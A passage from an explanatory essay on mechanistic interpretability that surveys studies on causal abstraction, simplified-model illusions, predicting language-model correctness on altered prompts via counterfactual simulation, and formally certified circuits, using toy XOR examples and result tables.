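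Causal abstraction can't easily settle the matter, because every result depends on the kind of map φ we allow. In the largest Pythia model tested, the score of linear maps rose over training roughly as the model's performance did, while a complex φ scored nearly 100% from the start. This seems to favour linear maps, and the researchers share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes score higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear φ can learn part of the task.

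Requiring φ to be linear wouldn't help much with the small logic networks, because reading variables directly from neurons is a special case of a linear φ, and even that left 159 perfect alignments.

#### Simplicity

Another common suggestion is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, and ask why we should reject an explanation for having one more node than an entirely different one. In their experiments, simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

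In the circuit with 24 readings, choosing the formula with the fewest gates still leaves at least two readings tied. In one, the first neuron computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither". In the other, the two neurons swap functions, which leaves the formula the same length.

The simplest explanation can be wrong, which is worse than a tie between explanations. The models M and S give the same outputs on all four inputs, but M copies X₁, while S copies X₂ when the inputs are equal and X₁ when they differ. Anyone who judged by outputs and simplicity would conclude that both models copy X₁, and would be wrong about S. To rely on simplicity, we need some reason to think that training produces networks that are simple in the terms we happen to use.

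#### Minimal circuits

Researchers often look for the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour. In our XOR network this gives another tie, since each half has two hidden units and six connections, and no smaller circuit gets all four answers right. Choosing one half would be a mistake anyway, because the network uses both. A minimal circuit is enough for the task, but it may leave out other parts the network uses. Even when there is only one smallest circuit, we still have to interpret it, and the 24 readings came from that step.

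Méloux and colleagues see more promise in a requirement from causal abstraction itself, that an explanation account for everything in the network and give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. This requirement rules out the claim that our XOR network only checks whether its inputs differ. If that claim were true, the sum half would make no difference to the answer. But if we run the network on (0, 0) and set h₃ to 1, its value on (0, 1), y rises from 0 to 0.5 and the answer changes from 0 to 1. Setting h₁ to 1 in the same way rules out the rival claim about the sum. The remaining account, that the network averages the two halves, is the true one.

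Like causal scrubbing, this requirement only tests a claim already in the explanation, that some parts of the network don't matter, so it is easier to justify than the other requirements. But in a dense network we would again have to decide which effects are small enough to ignore.

### Treating some rivals as the same explanation

Some of these rivals differ only in wording, so we could group equivalent explanations before counting them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes treating two interpretations as equivalent if they describe exactly the same models. This sensibly merges the pairs of XOR formulas that differ only in which state is labeled 1.

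The paper also offers a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without first saying what it is. Researchers make a variant of each model by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. They then check whether each model's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other model, where resemblance means how well a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other. Each round has two such comparisons. If s is the number of times in n rounds that a model's own variant is at least as close, the score is

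$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the models share an interpretation, a variant should win about half the comparisons, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If the variants always win, s is 2n and the score is 0.

The test worked well on a task with known answers. The researchers built transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 versions of each. Versions of the same procedure scored high with each other. Different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with each other but 0.01 with the counting procedures, so the score also reflects how different two procedures are.

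They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming who receives something. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families. Given the high scores within each family, a researcher might save work by studying a small Pythia model and applying the result to a larger one.

The test shares some assumptions with the methods it might replace. It measures resemblance with linear functions, and making the variants requires knowing which parts of a model don't matter. For the language models, researchers took this knowledge from circuits that others had found, but Méloux and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such circuits are unique.

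The definition must also limit which alignment maps are allowed. If φ could be any function, then by Theorem 1, every suitable network that performs a task would count as implementing every algorithm for it, and all those algorithms would be equivalent. The paper avoids this by tying each interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction.

Even with such a limit, the result depends on which inputs we check. If a model counts as an implementation whenever it passes the checks on (0, 0) and (1, 1), then "it copies its first input" and "it copies its second input" are equivalent until we also check (1, 0).

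## Do explanations found on some inputs predict behaviour on others?

The correct alignment of M predicts the right outputs on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the wrong alignment gets both wrong. If the same holds for trained networks, an explanation that is right about the mechanism should also predict behaviour on new inputs, while one that merely agrees on familiar inputs may fail. This is an empirical claim, and much of the interest in mechanisms depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, names predicting behaviour as one of the field's aims and lists generalisability among its open problems.

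### Simplified networks that match only on familiar data

Researchers often simplify a network by discarding some of the detail in its activations, which makes it easier to study. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified networks that match the original on familiar data also match it on new data.

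They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. In the string ( [ ] { }, for example, the next closing bracket has to be a round one, because only the round bracket is still open. The networks had two layers. The first seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second seemed to find the most recent open bracket at the same depth.

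A transformer looks back by means of attention. Each position computes a "query" and a "key", here lists of 32 numbers, and takes most of its information from the position whose key best fits its query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training strings.
- They sorted the queries and keys from those strings into clusters, and replaced each query or key with the centre of the nearest cluster.
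- They made each position attend only to its single best match. This simplification uses no data.

The original networks were perfect on bracket patterns they had seen in training, even when the types of bracket were different. They were almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting. With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified networks made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar patterns, but often disagreed with them on new patterns, where the originals were almost always right. With eight dimensions, the simplified networks did badly at nesting depths 11 and 12, which the originals could handle.

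The simplified queries and keys seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost some finer detail. In a string with only two levels of nesting, "at an odd depth" and "at depth 1" describe the same positions, so a network could use either. They differ once the string reaches depth 3, as X₁ and X₂ do on (1, 0). The real strings were deeper, but the simplified networks' mistakes fit the same pattern, as they tended to attend to a position an even number of places from the correct one.

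The four-dimensional version would lead someone to underestimate how well the network handles new patterns, whereas attending only to the best match would lead them to overestimate how well it handles deep nesting. This second simplification matched the original network well except on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes attended most to the right bracket but was also influenced by others, and the simplification removed that influence.

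#### Where the gap shrinks

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time and compared the effect on unseen Java functions with the effect on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified networks matched the originals less often in the new languages, but not clearly less often on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

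The largest gap was on words that had already appeared in the function. One head seemed to be an induction head, which copies from earlier text. When this head used only 16 of its 64 dimensions, the network's predictions for repeated words matched the original network's 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% of the time in another language. In a separate task, translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, there was no visible gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and only a small gap when the sequences got longer.

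These experiments show that a simplified network can agree with the original on familiar data, in its attention as well as its outputs, and still predict it badly on new data. They are weaker evidence that a correct account of the mechanism predicts well. The two-step account of the bracket networks implies that they will answer correctly on any new pattern and at any depth. The networks nearly always did so on new patterns, but were right on only 75% of deeper strings. So an account that is roughly right about the mechanism can predict behaviour on one kind of new input and not on another.

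### What a claim needs in order to carry over

Joshi and colleagues point to similar failures in language models. Researchers can sometimes read a concept from a network's activations with high accuracy, but changing the activations in the same direction doesn't reliably change the network's behaviour. In other cases, removing a circuit suppresses a behaviour on the test prompts, but the circuit is brittle on other data.

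They trace such failures to a mismatch between the question a study answers and the claim that researchers draw from it. They distinguish three kinds of question:

- An *associational* question asks whether two things go together, such as a pattern of activations and refusals.
- An *interventional* question asks whether changing one thing changes the other, on average over some set of prompts.
- A *counterfactual* question asks what would have happened on a particular prompt if something had been different.

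Each requires stronger evidence than the one before, but even an answer to a counterfactual question may not carry over to other prompts. Suppose a prompt got a model to help with a harmful request, and we knew that a certain change to its activations would have made it refuse. We would know this only about that one run. Joshi and colleagues say that to extend it to other prompts, we need a structural model, which describes how the variables determine one another.

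M's equations are such a model, and they are the same on (0, 0) and (1, 0). In a trained network, we need some evidence that the mechanism we found on familiar inputs also operates on new ones.

### Checking whether the known mechanism is at work

One way to get that evidence is to look for the mechanism on each new input. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct.

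They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. For each task, they took a high-level causal model from earlier research and located its variables with distributed alignment search, which had the highest accuracy on benchmarks for locating variables, including MIB.

| Task | What the model has to do | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | give the name that isn't repeated in a sentence | whether the answer is the first or second name |
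| PriceTag | say whether a price lies between two limits | whether the price is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one |
| RAVEL | name the country a city is in | the country |
| MMLU | answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | the position of the answer |
| UnlearnHP | follow an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter | whether to refuse |

#### Counterfactual simulation

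Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, swaps a variable from a new prompt into prompts that the model has already answered correctly. Suppose that in the new IOI prompt, Anna and Ben are at work and Anna gives somebody a book. The model answers "Ben", the second name. The method then works as follows:

1. Take an old prompt that the model answered correctly. For example, Carl and Dana are at work, Dana gives somebody a pen, and the model answers "Carl", the first name.
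2. Run the model on the old prompt, but copy in the activations that hold the position variable on the new prompt. If they hold "second", the answer should change from "Carl" to "Dana".
3. Repeat this with other old prompts, and measure how well the model's answers match the expected ones.
4. If the match is good, predict that "Ben" was correct. If it is poor, predict that the answer was wrong.

The reasoning is that if the variable from a new prompt works normally when moved to other prompts, the model probably used its usual procedure on the new prompt. If it doesn't, the model may have reached its answer there in some less reliable way.

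A second method, value probing, trains a classifier to read the variable's value from activations on prompts the model answered correctly. If the classifier is confident about the value on a new prompt, the method predicts that the model will answer correctly. It needs less compute at test time because it doesn't rerun the model on old prompts.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two standard ones. Confidence scores use the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Correctness probes are classifiers trained on activations from right and wrong answers, often at the last word of the prompt, regardless of what those activations cause.

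#### Scores on altered prompts

Half of the answers in each test set were correct. The measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing has an AUC-ROC of 0.5, and a perfect method has an AUC-ROC of 1.

Huang and colleagues then altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer. The results below compare counterfactual simulation with the best of four versions of the confidence score and with a correctness probe on the last word of the prompt.

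| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag: another currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL: another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU: a misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

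Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten such tests, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The IOI result is particularly good evidence that a mechanism can carry over to new inputs, because Huang and colleagues located the position variable using common American names and it still worked almost perfectly with the names of Chinese poets. The non-linear alignments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* did badly on new names, though that paper tested other models and measured IIA.

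#### Where the advantage disappears

On unaltered prompts, the older methods often did as well as counterfactual simulation or better. A probe on the last word scored 0.955 on PriceTag, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, and 0.940 on UnlearnHP, compared with 0.919. On MMLU, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. Huang and colleagues suggest that the high-level model for MMLU is too incomplete, since questions about law and algebra have little in common beyond the multiple-choice format.

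The size of the alteration matters too. In one RAVEL experiment, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country and then asked about a city somewhere else. The choice of country affected the model's error rate.

| Country of the examples | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
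| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

With Vietnamese cities, the model was almost as accurate as on ordinary prompts, and examining its internals gave no advantage. With cities in Suriname, the model's confidence became a poor guide to whether its answers were correct, while counterfactual simulation worked as well as before. We should expect this if several features correlate with correct answers on familiar prompts but only some of them help to produce those answers.

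The method's scores also depend on how we compare answers. In the PriceTag test with another currency symbol, the score of 0.856 came from extracting "yes" or "no" from the model's text. Comparing the probabilities of the first words instead gave 0.624, about the same as the older methods. To extract an answer, we need to know in advance what it looks like, which is harder for open-ended tasks. The repeated runs also take a lot of compute, which is why Huang and colleagues didn't try the method on a 70-billion-parameter model.

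#### Does a high IIA predict success?

Huang and colleagues found that variables with a higher IIA generally predicted correct answers better, but once IIA was close to 1, further increases no longer improved the predictions. Some activations in earlier layers had a high IIA but were weak predictors, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. This suggests that agreement under interventions is not enough, since otherwise the variables with the highest IIA should also be the best predictors. When two candidate variables have a similar IIA, they suggest also testing how well each one predicts correct answers.

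The two-input example shows another limit. Suppose we apply counterfactual simulation to M on the new input (1, 0). X₃ is 1 on this input, and copying it into a run on (0, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues allow our expectation to come from two sources, and whether this result matches it depends on which source we use.

| Source of the expected value | Correct alignment expects | Wrong alignment expects | Result |
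|---|---|---|---|
| M's own output on (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The new input, through Y₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we infer the variable's value from M's output, both alignments pass, because we never use the false link from X₂ to X₃. We expose the error only if we calculate the value from the input. Inferring the value from the output also lets a model pass when it stores the wrong value clearly and uses it normally. In the IOI example, the model might store "first", answer "Anna" and pass every swap.

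Huang and colleagues showed that features which cause the output are a better sign of whether an answer is right when the prompts change. To examine these features, they ran the model on each new prompt and looked at its activations. They didn't predict the answers from the high-level model alone, as we can for M on (1, 0), so their experiments don't show that knowing the mechanism lets us predict behaviour on new inputs.

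### Choosing inputs that separate the candidates

A researcher who wants to make a wider claim can start by choosing better test inputs. How the inputs vary often matters more than how many there are. Suppose we know that a network copies one of the four bits in its input, but not which one. Testing (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) doesn't help, because all four bits are the same in each input. Testing (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1) is enough to identify the copied bit.

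| Network copies | Output on (0, 0, 1, 1) | Output on (0, 1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| first input | 0 | 0 |
| second input | 0 | 1 |
| third input | 1 | 0 |
| fourth input | 1 | 1 |

These two inputs are enough only because we assumed that the network copies something. If it could compute any function of the four inputs, we would have to test all 16 combinations. With 20 binary features, there would be more than a million combinations. Researchers therefore have to use their hypothesis, and the most plausible alternatives to it, to decide which features to separate.

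For text, this means separating features that usually occur together, which is the positivity requirement applied to features of a prompt. Suppose a dataset contains only positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews. A part of the network that holds the topic would then pass any test for holding the sentiment. Adding negative film reviews and positive restaurant reviews would let a test tell the two apart.

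Separating features also matters for methods that find variables without labels. Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. Under stated assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale, unless some of them always change together.

Huang and colleagues chose their altered prompts on a similar principle. They defined a new kind of input relative to the mechanism rather than the training data, which is often unavailable. For instance, the mechanism for comparing prices shouldn't depend on the currency symbol, so they changed the symbol and kept the comparison the same. Friedman and colleagues separated two features of bracket strings by first changing the bracket types within familiar patterns, then changing the patterns too.

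The weakness of this approach is that researchers can only separate features they have thought of. Someone who had never thought about odd and even depths would have no particular reason to test strings that distinguish "odd" from "1".

### Proving agreement over a whole region

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to find circuits that provably match a network throughout a region of inputs. Given a network, a region and an unwanted kind of output, a verifier tries either to find an input in the region that produces such an output or to prove that there is none.

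To compare a circuit with the whole network, Hadad and colleagues join the two into one larger network that takes a single input and returns both outputs. They set the parts outside the circuit to a constant, usually zero. The verifier then checks whether the outputs ever differ by more than a tolerance δ. If it can rule this out, the circuit C satisfies

$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of one of the chosen examples},$$

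where f_C is the output of the circuit and f_G is the output of the whole network. "Within ε" means that every number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, may change by up to ε. In image classification, the output they compare is the raw score for the correct class.

The search starts with the whole network and goes through its parts one at a time. It removes a part only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the condition. An ordinary search follows the same steps but checks the condition only on the chosen examples.

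#### What the proofs cost

Hadad and colleagues tried both searches on four small image networks. In the network for handwritten digits, the parts were single units; in the other three, they were convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image.

| Task | Parts in the network | ε | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the region | Average parts in certified circuit | Average time for certified circuit |
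|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 units | 0.01 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects and animals | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft position on a runway | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary searches took less than half a second on average, and the circuits they found were only slightly smaller. But most of those circuits failed on at least one input in the region, even though every input there was very close to an example they had matched. So, at least for these networks, it is necessary to check nearby inputs.

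Each certificate covered only inputs close to three images. In the classification tasks, all three images belonged to the same class, but the certificate didn't cover every image of that class. The tolerance was also fairly generous, at 2 points of raw score for digits and 5 for traffic signs. A difference that large could sometimes change which class wins, although Hadad and colleagues also tested a version for digits that required the winning class to stay ahead.

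Enlarging the region makes the circuits less useful as simplifications. For handwritten digits, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average circuit size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 34 units, and the average computation time rose to 28 minutes. None of the ordinary digit circuits held at 0.05. For the runway network, circuits at an ε of 0.01 kept an average of 7.9 of the eight filters.

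For now, this method can't handle networks nearly as large as language models. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, while Llama-3-8B has about eight billion. Exact verification is NP-hard for networks of this type, so no known method stays fast as the networks grow. Some checks ran out of time even on these small networks. Hadad and colleagues expect verifiers to improve and suggest statistical guarantees as a direction for future work.

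### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate rules out disagreement greater than the tolerance within its region. Suppose we treat M's inputs as real numbers and compare M with the explanation "it copies its second input", within 0.1 of (0, 0) and (1, 1). In these regions, X₁ and X₂ can differ by up to 0.2. The verifier would reject the explanation with a tolerance of zero, but certify it with a tolerance of 0.2 or more, because (1, 0) is far outside both regions.

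A smaller tolerance or a larger region would solve this problem, but neither is enough to identify the mechanism. In the XOR network with a "difference half" and a "sum half", either half can replace the whole network on all four inputs, even if each input value moves by up to 0.1.

| Region | y in the whole network | y with the difference half alone | y with the sum half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
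| near (0, 0) or (1, 1) | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| near (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

The network answers 1 if y is above 0.25, so both halves always give the same answer as the whole. We could certify either half as matching the network, although the two compute the answer differently.

Hadad and colleagues give an example in which this happens on every possible input. Their network takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines six parts by exclusive or, written ⊕:

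$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0.$$

The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the output is always x₂. A circuit that contains only v₁ gives the right output by reading x₂ directly, without using x₁. A circuit that contains v₂ and v₄ also gives the right output, but it computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), which depends on x₁ at both steps.

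Hadad and colleagues use the example to distinguish several meanings of "minimal". The circuit with v₁ alone is the smallest possible. The circuit with v₂ and v₄ is larger, but it is also minimal in the sense that we can't remove anything from it without changing the output. Since v₃ can replace v₂ and v₅ can replace v₄, five circuits are minimal in this sense, including the one with v₁ alone, and all of them match the network on every input.

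They also offer a stricter certificate, which lets the parts outside the circuit take any values that some input in the region produces, instead of fixing them at zero. If all the removed parts take their values from the same other input, those values cancel, whether we keep only v₁ or keep v₂ and v₄. Both circuits therefore pass, and the stricter certificate doesn't decide between them.

They fail only if we let each removed part take its value from a different input, which lets us combine values that no single input produces. With v₁ alone, for example, we could have v₂ = 1 and v₃ = 0, which would reverse the output. Every circuit that leaves out any of v₁ to v₅ fails this test, because each of those parts can change the output while the others stay fixed. The claim that the network only reads x₂ directly is therefore false as an account of everything it does, although its outputs match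 that claim on all four inputs.
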